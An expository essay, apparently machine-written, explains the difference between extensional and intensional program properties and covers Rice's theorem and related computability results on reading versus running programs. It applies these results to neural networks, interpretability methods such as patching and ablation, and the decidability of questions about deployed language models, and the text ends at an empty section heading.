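# Extensional and Intensional Properties: What a Model's Internal Algorithm Can and Cannot Show About the Function It Computes

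## What separates a property of a function from a property of the program that computes it?

Computability theory distinguishes two kinds of properties of a program. An extensional property belongs to the function the program computes, meaning the pairing of inputs with outputs. Intensional properties, such as length, speed and method, belong to the program itself. The distinction is old and uncontroversial for ordinary programs, but it has become practically important since researchers began to study the internal workings of neural networks. Their findings mostly concern how a network computes, while people who rely on those findings usually want to know what the network will output.

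### Two ways to add

Here are two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
Program A                     Program B

total = 0                     return n * (n + 1) / 2
for i = 1 to n:
    total = total + i
return total
```

Both programs return 10 when given 4. Program A computes the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, while Program B computes 5, 20 and 10. Given a million, A performs a million additions, while B still performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. A short induction proves that they return the same result for every n. If the total after n − 1 steps is (n − 1)n/2, then adding n makes it n(n + 1)/2.

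In the modern sense, a function is its set of input-output pairs. Abramsky (2014), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, writes this principle as f = g exactly when f(x) = g(x) for every x. A and B therefore compute the same function, which makes them *extensionally equal*. They are still different programs, because a program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow, and their texts differ. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, since you can always add steps that don't change the output.

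Extensional equality requires two programs to agree on every input in a stated set, so a long run of agreement does not establish it. Suppose the machine stores whole numbers in 32 bits, so that anything above 4,294,967,295 wraps round to start again from zero. At n = 65,536 the product n(n + 1) passes that limit, and B returns 32,768. Program A, which never forms the product, correctly returns 2,147,516,416. On this machine the two programs agree on the first 65,535 inputs and differ on the next.

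A program that runs forever on some inputs computes a *partial function*, which has no output on those inputs. A *total function* has an output on every input.

### The formal test

Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state the standard test. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₘ for the function, possibly partial, that program m computes. A property is then simply a set P of programs. P is extensional if, for all m and n,

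φₘ = φₙ ⇒ (m ∈ P ⇔ n ∈ P).

A property P is extensional if, whenever programs m and n compute the same function, m has P exactly when n does. Otherwise, P is intensional. To prove a property intensional, it is enough to find two programs that compute the same function, only one of which has the property. Programs A and B are such a pair for "contains a loop". To prove a property extensional, it is enough to state it using only the program's inputs and outputs, as in "returns 10 on input 4".

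The term "intensional" covers many levels of detail about a program. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) describes a spectrum of increasingly strict standards for treating two programs as the same: they behave alike, they also use the same resources, or their texts are identical. Computer viruses sometimes work at the level of the text, selecting targets by patterns in the code regardless of what the code does.

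An algorithm is more specific than the function a program computes but less specific than the program's text. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other takes the remainder on division. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse isn't true, because a program could find the remainder by long division. A program therefore has one text and one function but many algorithms, at different levels of detail, and talk of "the" algorithm inside a network means little until someone specifies the level.

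### Neural networks as programs

A neural network is a program in which designers choose a fixed pattern of arithmetic and training sets the *weights*, the numbers that the arithmetic uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a language model as a function h: Σ* → ℝ^|Σ|, where Σ is a set of tokens (words or pieces of words) and Σ* is the set of all finite strings of them. The function maps each string to a list of scores, one for each token that could come next, and a separate step uses the scores to pick the next token.

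The calculation from string to scores is a *forward pass*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it runs through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the core of it, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Each position in the text has a list of numbers, and h_ℓ stands for all these lists after layer ℓ. Each layer adds the output of an attention part to the lists, then the output of an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") part. The attention part, made up of several *attention heads*, moves information from one position to another. The lists after this first addition are called h′_ℓ, and the MLP part transforms them separately at each position. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*.

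The equation makes it easy to build two different networks that compute the same function. A layer whose output weights are all zero adds nothing, so inserting one gives the network an extra layer without changing any score.

Someone with *black-box access* to a network can only run it on chosen inputs, while someone with *white-box access* can also read its weights and activations. Abramsky makes the same distinction for programs in general. A user who can only call a program observes finitely many of its input-output pairs, but a user who has the code can compute with the code itself.

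Mechanistic interpretability uses white-box access to a network to work out how it produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers one picture of a trained network, in which its parameters implement algorithms and different parts of the network carry out different steps. Researchers often describe networks in terms of *features* and *network circuits*. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in activation space, that tracks some concept and changes the related behaviour when an experimenter alters it. A network circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to produce a particular behaviour.

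To test such a claim, researchers interfere with the forward pass. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and a second prompt that names the Colosseum. In *patching*, the experimenter runs the second prompt, saves the activations of some chosen components S, inserts them into a run on the first prompt and lets the remaining calculation proceed as usual. If the top answer flips from Paris to Rome, then S carries information about which landmark the prompt named. Barez and colleagues define the effect on input x as

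s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M a measure of its output, such as the gap between the scores for the right and the wrong answer. *Ablation* uses the same formula but replaces the activations with zeros or with their average. A circuit counts as necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and as sufficient if the behaviour survives the replacement of everything outside it.

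The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model that has picked up the pattern should continue with C. Barez and colleagues recount how two heads do this in a small two-layer transformer. A head in the earlier layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in the later layer matches on that information to locate C and copies it forward as the prediction.

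### Sorting some examples

That description of the two heads is intensional, because a program with no heads could compute the same function. A language model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so a very large but finite lookup table could list the scores for every prompt.

| Property of a language model | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never outputs a given word, on any input | Extensional | The input-output pairs settle it |
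| Small changes to the input make only small changes to the output | Extensional | It refers only to distances between inputs and between outputs |
| Answers 90% of a fixed test correctly | Extensional | It depends on a finite list of pairs |
| Gives the same answer to a question in French as in English | Extensional | It compares outputs on matched inputs |
| Takes two seconds to answer | Intensional | Programs A and B differ in speed |
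| Has 48 layers | Intensional | A layer that adds zero changes the count and no output |
| This attention head copies earlier tokens | Intensional | The lookup table has no heads |
| A direction in layer 10 tracks whether the text is French | Intensional | The lookup table has no layers |

Dantsin and Wolpert illustrate the distinction with running time and robustness to small input changes. They treat robustness as continuity, in the calculus sense, of the function a network computes, so all networks that compute the same function are equally robust, however they are built.

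Whether a property is extensional or intensional does not depend on whether it can be observed from outside the program. Running time is intensional, yet anyone with a stopwatch can measure it without reading the code. "Never outputs this word" is extensional, but no amount of ordinary use can confirm it, because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

### Rules, pairs and levels

Abramsky recalls an older notion in which a function was given by its rule, so A and B would count as two functions. The modern view, which identifies a function with its input-output pairs, replaced it partly because nobody had adequately formalised the older one. Extensionality has clear axioms, while Abramsky describes intensionality as a "loose baggy monster" because people use the term for so many different notions. Kavvos traces the idea of intensionality to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction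 between reference and sense. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently.

*Intensional*, the word used here, is different from *intentional*. The two are easy to mix up, and even the keyword list of Abramsky's own paper has "intentionality". Philosophers call a state intentional when it is about something, as a belief or a desire is. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that interpretability should aim at such states in AI systems, because it matters a great deal whether a system represents an earthquake as a fact or as a goal.

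Cognitive science makes a similar distinction. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, noted that a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates can both carry out a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, using algorithms that have little in common. The paper listed four levels of description, which Marr reduced to three in the book *Vision* (1982) and illustrated with a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it works on decimal numerals, starting from the right and carrying. At the hardware level, it uses wires and transistors, whereas a child adding by the same method uses a brain.

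Marr's computational level is close to the function but broader, because it also includes the reasons for computing that function, which no set of input-output pairs contains. For example, a cash register should add rather than multiply partly because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the scheme to neural networks to distinguish two standards for an explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Program B, offered as an explanation of Program A, would meet the first standard but not the second. The levels are harder to separate in a network than in a cash register,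 however. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of a network may have parts that belong to both.

### What it could mean that the algorithm does not show the function

The complete program determines the function, because the weights and the exact arithmetic, including rounding, fix the scores for every possible prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how unusual this makes the science, since researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. The claim that a model's internal algorithm cannot show what function it computes is therefore false if it means that the information is missing from the weights. How much a reader is entitled to conclude from the weights, or from a simplified account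 of them, is open to dispute. Taken as a claim about what a reader can conclude, it has three readings, which need different evidence.

The most sweeping reading is that no general procedure can determine from a program which function it computes. Rice's theorem establishes a result of this kind for ordinary programs, and Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version for an idealised recurrent network. This reading rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so complete success is still possible in particular cases. For example, the induction above showed in one line what Programs A and B compute on a machine with unlimited whole numbers.

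Another reading is that a procedure exists but would take too much computation to run. Confirming by brute force that a model never outputs a certain word would require trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens alone. White-box access might reduce the computation needed, by an amount that depends on the network and the question.

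The last reading concerns summaries, and it comes closest to what interpretability researchers produce. Seiller argues that a full list of a network's matrices, although it specifies the computation, should not generally count as an informative algorithm, because an algorithm ought to be a description that people can grasp and pass on. Seiller therefore asks that the description be much shorter than the program. A short description can still determine the output for every input, as n(n + 1)/2 does for every n, but not if it names steps without specifying what they do. Seiller's example is the "mod" in Euclid's algorithm, which determines nothing until someone says what it means and over which numbers. "This head copies earlier tokens" is imprecise in the same way, since it does not specify which tokens, how strongly, or on what inputs.

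A description can also leave something out. Suppose we add one line to the top of Program A, "if n = 1,729, return 0". The description "a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n" would still be true of nearly all the new program's text, and an experimenter who ablated the loop would get wrong outputs for every input of 1 or more except 1,729. But a reader who relied on the description would predict the wrong output for 1,729, and would find nothing in it that suggested checking that input.

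## What can a general method learn about a function by reading its program?

Anyone with the full text of the altered Program A, not just a description of its loop, could find the extra line and predict the output for 1,729. Computability theory studies whether a single method could do this for every program. The answer is mostly no. Theorems proved from the 1930s onward establish the limits and identify the one respect in which reading a program does help.

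### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is *decidable* if a single procedure, given the text of any program, always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does. Trivial properties are decidable because a procedure can give the same answer every time. By Rice's theorem, no other extensional property is decidable. Rice proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) for sets of whole numbers, each given by a program that lists its members. Textbooks now usually state the theorem for partial functions.

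The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w. Suppose a procedure H could. Then we could write a program C that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. C loops forever if H returns yes and halts if H returns no. Given its own text, C halts exactly when H returns no, so H is wrong about C.

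Now suppose that someone had a decider Z for the property "always outputs 0". Given any M and w, they could write this program, with M and w copied into its text.

```
Program T

input x
run M on w
return 0
```

If M halts on w, T reaches its last line and returns 0 for every input x. Otherwise, T never reaches that line and returns nothing on any input. We could therefore find out whether M halts on w by running Z on the text of T to check whether T always outputs 0. No procedure can determine halting for every M and w, so Z cannot exist.

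The general proof replaces "return 0" with any program that has the property.

1. Let P be an extensional property that is not trivial. Consider the function that has no output on any input, and suppose that programs for it lack P. (If they have P, work with "lacks P" instead, since a decider for either becomes a decider for the other when we swap its answers.)
2. Some program G has P, because P is not trivial.
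3. Given M and w, write a program T that runs M on w, then runs G on the input x and returns the result.
4. If M halts on w, T computes the same function as G, so T has P. If M does not halt on w, T computes the function with no outputs, so T lacks P.
5. A decider for P, applied to T, would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

Step 4 of the proof requires P to be extensional. T and G have different texts, so the step would fail for a property such as "contains a loop".

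*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces the theorem with the function that adds 1 to its input. No procedure can decide which programs compute even this function. The difficulty doesn't depend on the function being complicated, because a programmer can put any other computation before the line that adds 1.

### Reading compared with running

Hoyrup and Rojas (2017), in *On the Information Carried by Programs About the Objects they Compute*, ask what information a program provides beyond the function it computes. Their slides on the same work restate each of the classical theorems as a comparison between reading a program (white-box access) and running it (black-box access).

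Black-box access to a program for a partial function lets a method run the program on many inputs in parallel and record outputs as they arrive. Suppose such a method decides some property of the function. If the program never outputs anything, the method must still answer after a finite time, without having received any output. Any function could have a program slow enough to output nothing in that time, so the method must give the same answer for every function. Black-box access can therefore decide only trivial properties of partial functions, those that hold for all of them or for none, and by Rice's theorem, the same is true of white-box access.

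### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Semi-decidability is a weaker requirement than decidability. A property is *semi-decidable* if a single procedure halts on every program that has the property and runs forever on every other program. "Outputs 0 on input 5" is semi-decidable: run the program on 5, and halt if it returns 0. So is "outputs a given word on some input", because we can run the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, until the word appears. Both procedures use the program only by running it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that also reading the program's text would not make any more extensional properties of partial functions semi-decidable.

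A *finite part* of a function f is a function that has finitely many of f's input-output pairs and is undefined on all other inputs. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, f has a semi-decidable extensional property exactly when some finite part of f has it. Each such property can therefore be described by a possibly infinite list of finite tables, and a function has the property exactly when it contains all the pairs in at least one table. Rice conjectured the corresponding result for sets in 1953. The theorem is also named after Norman Shapiro, whose paper appeared in 1956.

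The proof shows that if a property broke this rule, a semi-decider S for it would let us detect that a program M *never* halts on w. That is impossible, because we could then decide the halting problem by running M on w alongside the detector and waiting for one of them to halt. The proof has two parts.

Under the extension rule, if f has the property, so does every computable function g that has all of f's input-output pairs and possibly more. Suppose g lacked the property. We could then write a program that, on input x, runs two computations in parallel and returns the first result. One computes f(x). The other runs M on w and, if M halts, computes g(x). The results cannot conflict, because g agrees with f wherever f has an output. If M never halts on w, the program computes f, so S halts on it. If M halts, the program computes g, so S runs forever. S would therefore detect that M never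 halts on w.

The finite-part rule is that if f has the property, so does some finite part of f. Suppose f has the property but no finite part of it does. Write a program that, on input x, runs M on w for x steps. The program returns f(x) if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. If M never halts on w, this program computes f, so S halts on it. If M halts after t steps, the program has outputs only for inputs below t, so it computes a finite part of f and S runs forever. S would again detect that M never halts.

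The extension rule implies that the property "never outputs a given word" is not semi-decidable. A program with no outputs has this property, and every function extends the function with no outputs, so if the property were semi-decidable, every program would have it, which is false. There is an easy general procedure for finding a violation if one exists, but no general procedure for confirming that none does. For "always outputs 0", no general procedure can confirm either the property or its failure. The finite-part rule excludes a procedure that confirms the property, and the extension rule excludes one that confirms its failure, since the function with no outputs also fails it.

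Rice's theorem also follows. If a property is decidable, then both it and its opposite are semi-decidable. The function with no outputs has one of the two, so by the extension rule every other function has it too. Rice's own proof instead used the set of all whole numbers. It showed that any non-trivial semi-decidable class of sets includes this set, but a class and its opposite cannot both include it.

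In *A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem*, Rauzy (2023) interprets the two theorems as showing that information about a machine's behaviour "can be obtained only by running this machine".

### Programs that always halt

These proofs all build programs that may fail to halt. Suppose instead that every program under examination is guaranteed to halt on every input. Rice found that a guarantee of this kind changes nothing for sets. If a program lists a set, we can confirm that a number belongs to the set when it appears in the list, but no finite part of the list can rule out that a number will appear later. The guarantee does help for functions. The property "outputs 0 on input 5" becomes decidable, because we can run the program on 5 and check the result.

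"Always outputs 0" stays undecidable even so. Given M and w, write this program.

```
Program U

input x
run M on w for x steps
if M has halted: return 1
otherwise: return 0
```

Program U always halts, and it always outputs 0 exactly when M never halts on w.

This is a special case of the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, which Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved together and Grigori Tseitin proved independently. The theorem applies to any procedure that decides an extensional property for all programs that always halt. For every total computable function f, there is a number k such that the procedure gives the same answer for f and for every total computable function that agrees with f on the inputs 0 to k − 1. The answer therefore depends on finitely many values of the function, and black-box access would have been enough to find them.

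This is less obvious than it may look. A decider halts after finitely many steps, but in those steps it can read the whole program, which determines f on every input. One might expect a clever decider to use that information.

The proof uses a program that contains a copy of its own text. A theorem of Stephen Kleene shows how to write one. Suppose the decider returns yes for f. We can then write a program R that, on input x, runs the decider on R's own text for x steps and returns f(x) if the decider has not yet returned yes. The decider must return yes for R after some number of steps, k, because otherwise R would compute f on every input and yes would be the correct verdict. For inputs below k, R returns the values of f. For inputs from k onwards, R searches for a total function g that agrees with f below k but lacks the property, and returns g(x). If such a g existed, R would compute g,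 and the decider's yes would be wrong. So no such g exists, which means the first k values of f determine the verdict.

The argument so far doesn't explain how R can carry out its search, since no procedure can list exactly the programs that always halt. The full proof first uses another self-referring program to show that if any suitable g exists, then one exists that equals 0 from some input onwards. A program can list functions of that kind and test each one with the decider.

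### A property for which reading helps

The remaining case is semi-deciding properties of total functions, where Richard Friedberg found a property in 1958 that white-box access can semi-decide and black-box access cannot. The simplest account of it uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, which researchers introduced in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, an idea that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) sums up as "description = program". As *On information content in certain objects* (2023) explains, a string of n zeros has a complexity of at most about log₂ n, whereas a random string of length n almost surely has a complexity of about n. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a constant.

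Writing a whole number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. Call n *compressible* if K(n) < log₂ n − 1, meaning that some program that outputs n is noticeably shorter than n's binary form. The number 2^1,000,000 is compressible. Infinitely many numbers are not, because there are more numbers of each binary length than programs short enough to compress them. We can confirm that a number is compressible by running all the short enough programs in parallel until one outputs it, but no general procedure can confirm that a number is incompressible.

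In Hoyrup and Rojas's version of Friedberg's example, a total function f has the property if it is 0 on every input, or if the first input where it is nonzero is a compressible number.

A method with only black-box access to f cannot semi-decide this property. If f is 0 everywhere, the method must halt after checking finitely many outputs, all of them 0. But it would also halt on a function that gives those same outputs and has its first non-zero output later, at an incompressible number, where halting is a mistake.

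Someone with the program p can tell when to stop checking inputs. Let |p| be the length of p in bits, and let c be the number of bits needed to add the instruction "run p on 0, 1, 2, ... and return the first input with a non-zero output". The method runs p on every input below 2^(|p| + c + 2). If the first non-zero output appears at some n in this range, the method searches for a short program for n and halts if it finds one. If every output is 0, it halts immediately. Halting is safe even if f has a non-zero output further on. If the first one comes at some n ≥ 2^(|p| + c + 2), then p with the added instruction is a program for n of length at most |p| + c. Since log₂ n − 1 is at least |p| + c + 1, n is compressible, and f has the property.

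The method is computationally infeasible. For a program of only 100 bits, with c = 20, it would check 2^122 inputs, or about 5 × 10^36. It also makes very little use of white-box access, because it runs the program and measures its length but never examines its instructions.

### Why only the length helps

Hoyrup and Rojas proved in general that a property of total functions is semi-decidable from a program for f exactly when it is semi-decidable from black-box access to f together with any upper bound on K(f). The length of any program for f is such a bound. Rauzy traces the idea to a remark by Émile Borel in 1912. Someone who can only approximate a number can never be sure which number it is, and Borel suggested that also knowing the size of its definition might be enough to identify it.

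One direction is immediate, since anyone who has a program can run it and measure its length. For the other direction, we must replace a semi-decider S that reads programs with a procedure that has only black-box access to f and a bound k. The bound helps because only finitely many programs have length k or less, and at least one of them computes f.

Suppose for the moment that all these candidate programs always halt. The procedure runs each candidate on more and more inputs and crosses it out if an output ever differs from f's. Meanwhile, it runs S on each candidate and ticks those on which S halts. It stops when every candidate has a cross or a tick. A candidate that computes f never gets a cross, so if the procedure stops, that candidate has a tick and f has the property. If f has the property, the procedure will stop, because every candidate either differs from f on some input and gets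 a cross, or computes f and gets a tick. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) gives this short proof for programming languages in which every program halts.

In an ordinary language, a candidate might agree with f wherever it halts but loop forever on some input. It would never get a cross, and it might never get a tick. Hoyrup and Rojas deal with this using self-referring programs. For any programs a and b, they build a hybrid that behaves like a until S halts on the hybrid's own text, and from then on produces the outputs of b. Their procedure searches for a program a such that S halts on the hybrid of a with every candidate b, and the outputs a had produced by then all match f. If the search succeeds, f has the property, because one of the candidates computes f, so the hybrid made with it also computes f, and S has halted on that hybrid. Conversely, if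 f has the property, the search succeeds, because any program for f will serve as a.

Hoyrup and Rojas show that no procedure can turn black-box access to f and a bound on K(f) into a program for f. For infinite sequences of bits, the best a procedure can do is make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a correct program, with no signal that it has settled. For semi-deciding extensional properties, however, black-box access and a bound are enough, so a general method gains nothing from a program's loops, variables or algorithm beyond what it could get by running the program and knowing its length.

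### Tasks for which the program gives more

That conclusion depends on the task. The table combines the classical results with those of Hoyrup and Rojas. "Program" stands for white-box access, "running" for black-box access, and "bound" for black-box access together with an upper bound on K(f). An equals sign means the kinds of access on either side allow the same tasks, and > means the one on the left allows strictly more.

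| Task | Partial functions | Total functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide a property | program = bound = running (Rice) | program = bound = running (Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin) |
| Semi-decide a property | program = bound = running (Rice–Shapiro) | program = bound > running (Friedberg; Hoyrup and Rojas) |
| Semi-decide a property, with correct answers to the halting problem on request | program > bound = running | program = bound > running |
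| Semi-decide a question about f and a second function h, with black-box access to h | program > bound > running | bound > running; whether program > bound is open |

For partial functions, access to the halting problem makes the text of a program more useful. For example, a function has no output on any input if a search for an output would never halt, and someone with the text can use this access to check that. Someone who can only run the program sees no outputs and has to keep waiting, even with a bound on the complexity, because an output could still arrive.

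In the bottom row, the text helps for a different reason. Consider programs that take no input, so that the only extensional fact about each, ignoring its output, is whether it halts. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let t(e) be the number of steps that program e takes to halt, or 0 if it never halts. The task is to semi-decide the statement "program e never halts, or h is not the function t". With the text, we know the number e, so we can look up h(e) and check whether program e halts after exactly that many steps. If it doesn't, the statement is true. In parallel, we look for any other place where h differs from t. If h equals t, then h(e) shows whether program e halts, but an observer who can only watch the program run doesn't know e and so can't look this up. A bound is useless here as well, because some very short programs halt and others do not.

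Some tasks of intermediate difficulty allow a procedure to change its verdict up to a fixed number of times. For example, it starts with no, may change to yes, and may then change back to no, but cannot change again. In 1984 Victor Selivanov found a property of partial functions for which white-box access does more than black-box access under this rule. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that a bound on K(f) accounts for the whole difference, both here and for any other fixed number of changes.

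### Languages in which every program halts

A programming language can also guarantee halting. In a *primitive recursive* language, every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, as the loop in Program A does, so every program halts. Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for such languages. Hoyrup shows that, in these languages, a method with white-box access can decide some properties that no method with black-box access can even semi-decide.

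Hoyrup's example again depends on size. Number the programs of the language 0, 1, 2 and so on, and choose a computable bound h(n) that never decreases and eventually exceeds every number. A function f has the property if, for every n, some program numbered h(n) or lower reproduces the first n values of f. If we know that program i computes f, we need to check only the finitely many n for which h(n) is below i. For all larger n the condition holds because program i itself reproduces the values. Each check finishes because every program in the language halts. With only black-box access, the checking would never end, because a later value of f could always break the condition.

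Hoyrup proves that every decidable or semi-decidable property in such a language comes from combining conditions of this kind with checks on finitely many values of f. "Always outputs 0" is still undecidable there, because running M for x steps, as Program U does, needs only a loop of fixed length.

### What the theorems leave possible

Rice noted in 1953 that the theorem limits only general methods: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the same caution when it states the theorem. A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because a procedure that prints the right answer and halts decides it, although we may not know which procedure that is.

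The slogan that one can learn a program's behaviour only by running it applies to general methods. The induction for Programs A and B did not require running either program, but it does not contradict the slogan because it was an argument about two particular texts.

The theorems also allow a general method that sometimes gives up. A checker could return "yes", "no" or "don't know" for every program and never be wrong. For a non-trivial extensional property, it must return "don't know" for infinitely many programs, because if there were only finitely many, adding a list of their correct answers would produce a decider. But it can still handle most of the programs that anyone cares about. Another approach is to require programmers to supply a proof with each program, so that a machine only has to check the proof, which is decidable.

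The same theorems also limit what can be proved about programs. For any set of proof rules that never proves a falsehood and whose proofs a machine can check, there is a program that always outputs 0 although the rules cannot prove that it does. If the rules could prove it in every true case, a search through all possible proofs would semi-decide "always outputs 0", which is impossible by the Rice–Shapiro theorem. The theorem does not identify these programs, and stronger rules may well work for any given one of them.

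### Intensional properties can be undecidable too

Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties. Some intensional properties are easy to decide, but not all are. We can decide whether a program contains a loop instruction by searching its text. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which we can decide by running it for seven steps.

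"Runs in polynomial time" is also intensional, and it is undecidable. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on inputs of length n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as 5n³ + 10. Given M and w, we can write the following program.

```
Program V

input x
let n be the length of x
run M on w for n steps
if M has halted: count to 2^n
return 0
```

Given a program M and an input w, let V be the program that, on any input of length n, simulates M on w for n steps, counts to 2^n if M has halted by then, and returns 0. V runs in polynomial time if M never halts on w, but if M halts after t steps, V takes exponential time on every input of length t or more. A general method for deciding whether a program runs in polynomial time would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Since every version of V outputs 0 on every input, even someone who knew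 exactly which function each of these programs computes would have no general method for telling the fast ones from the slow ones.

Other researchers have looked for versions of Rice's theorem that cover intensional properties directly. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) cites two such efforts, by Andrea Asperti in 2008 and by Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen in 2016.

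## Do these theorems apply to neural networks?

Rice's theorem and related theorems concern programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. They also apply to theoretical neural networks defined to have those abilities. A network on a real computer has finite memory and accepts inputs of limited length, so questions about its outputs can in principle be answered by running it on every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation this requires, which is the subject of complexity theory.

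### A Rice theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its activations from each step to the next. Dantsin and Wolpert found none of the existing formal definitions suitable, so they based their own on the *abacus machine*, a very simple computer. It has an unlimited row of registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size, and a finite list of instructions of four kinds: halt, set a register to 0, add 1 and subtract 1. The add and subtract instructions also let the machine jump to another instruction when a register holds 0. Abacus machines can compute every computable function.

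The paper adds three instructions to this for network arithmetic, which add two vectors (lists of numbers), multiply a vector by a matrix, and apply the ReLU function max(0, r), which replaces negative numbers with 0. All numbers are exact fractions, and a machine may run forever.

The proof uses a procedure, f, that turns any network machine into an ordinary program for the same function, once we have numbered all possible sequences of vectors. A second procedure, g, does the reverse. A numbering of machines with translators in both directions is called *acceptable*, and Rice's theorem holds for every such numbering.

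1. Suppose a procedure D decides a non-trivial extensional property P of network machines.
2. Given an ordinary program, translate it with g and run D on the result. This decides whether the program's translation has P.
3. That is an extensional property of ordinary programs, because programs for the same function have translations for the same function.
4. It is also non-trivial. Some network machine has P. Translate it with f, then back with g, and the result computes the same function, so it has P too. The same argument works for a machine that lacks P.
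5. Rice's theorem says that no procedure decides such a property, so D cannot exist.

The translator g barely has to change the program, because network machines already include the four abacus instructions. It can reuse the program's own instructions and add steps that convert the input and output. The resulting machine need not multiply a vector by a matrix. The theorem would still hold without the three network instructions, as it would for any device that contains a general-purpose computer, so it reveals little about the arithmetic that makes something a neural network.

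In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that even a simple recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, points out that the simulation needs two unrealistic assumptions. The network must be able to keep computing for any length of time after reading its input, and its activations must have unlimited precision. With unlimited precision, a single activation can hold an entire memory in its digits, whereas a 16-bit activation can hold only 16 bits.

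Merrill studied what networks can compute when they perform one step per input symbol and each activation has only about log n bits on an input of length n. Merrill analyzed these networks by scaling up their weights until every unit behaves like a switch. A simple recurrent network with k units then has at most 2^k internal states, which makes it a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Rice's theorem fails for finite automata. To find out whether one ever accepts an input, we can list the states it can reach and check whether any is an accepting state. Merrill's own experiments found that trained networks sometimes learn strategies that this analysis excludes. But any recurrent network with a fixed number of activations, each stored in a fixed number of bits, has finitely many states, so the same search works in principle.

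Undecidability returns if the memory can grow with the input, even slowly. Suppose a machine reads one symbol per step and keeps two counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any program M. The machine can ignore the symbols' values, run one step of this simulation for each symbol it reads, and accept once M has halted. It then accepts at least one input if and only if M halts. On an input of n symbols, each counter needs only about log n bits.

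### Long reasoning and external memory

A transformer's forward pass on a given prompt takes a fixed number of operations, so it always ends. A language model that reasons at length runs many forward passes, each adding one token. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token and sees only the last L tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible windows of text. If the model hasn't stopped after that many steps, some window must have repeated, and the model will keep repeating the same sequence of tokens. It is therefore decidable whether the model will ever stop or write a given word. If the model picks tokens at random, we can treat the random numbers as part of the input, as long as there is a limit on how many it uses.

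External memory, such as a file that the model can read and edit, changes the idealised case. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules attached to an unlimited memory, so a model that could follow any such table without error, using an unlimited file, could run any program. The program would be stored in the file, and the model's weights would stay the same. It would then be undecidable whether this model, given an arbitrary file, ever writes a certain word.

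A deployed model's file has to fit on a disk, so the system again has finitely many states. That makes the question decidable, but it doesn't give a fast way to decide it. Turing's argument also works with a time limit. Suppose a procedure H could predict, in at most half a trillion steps, whether any given program halts within a trillion steps when given its own text. Program C from the halting proof, built around this H and given its own text, would halt within the limit exactly when H predicted it would not. So no general method can reliably predict what programs will do in much less time than it takes to run them.

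### Traits that are not properties of functions

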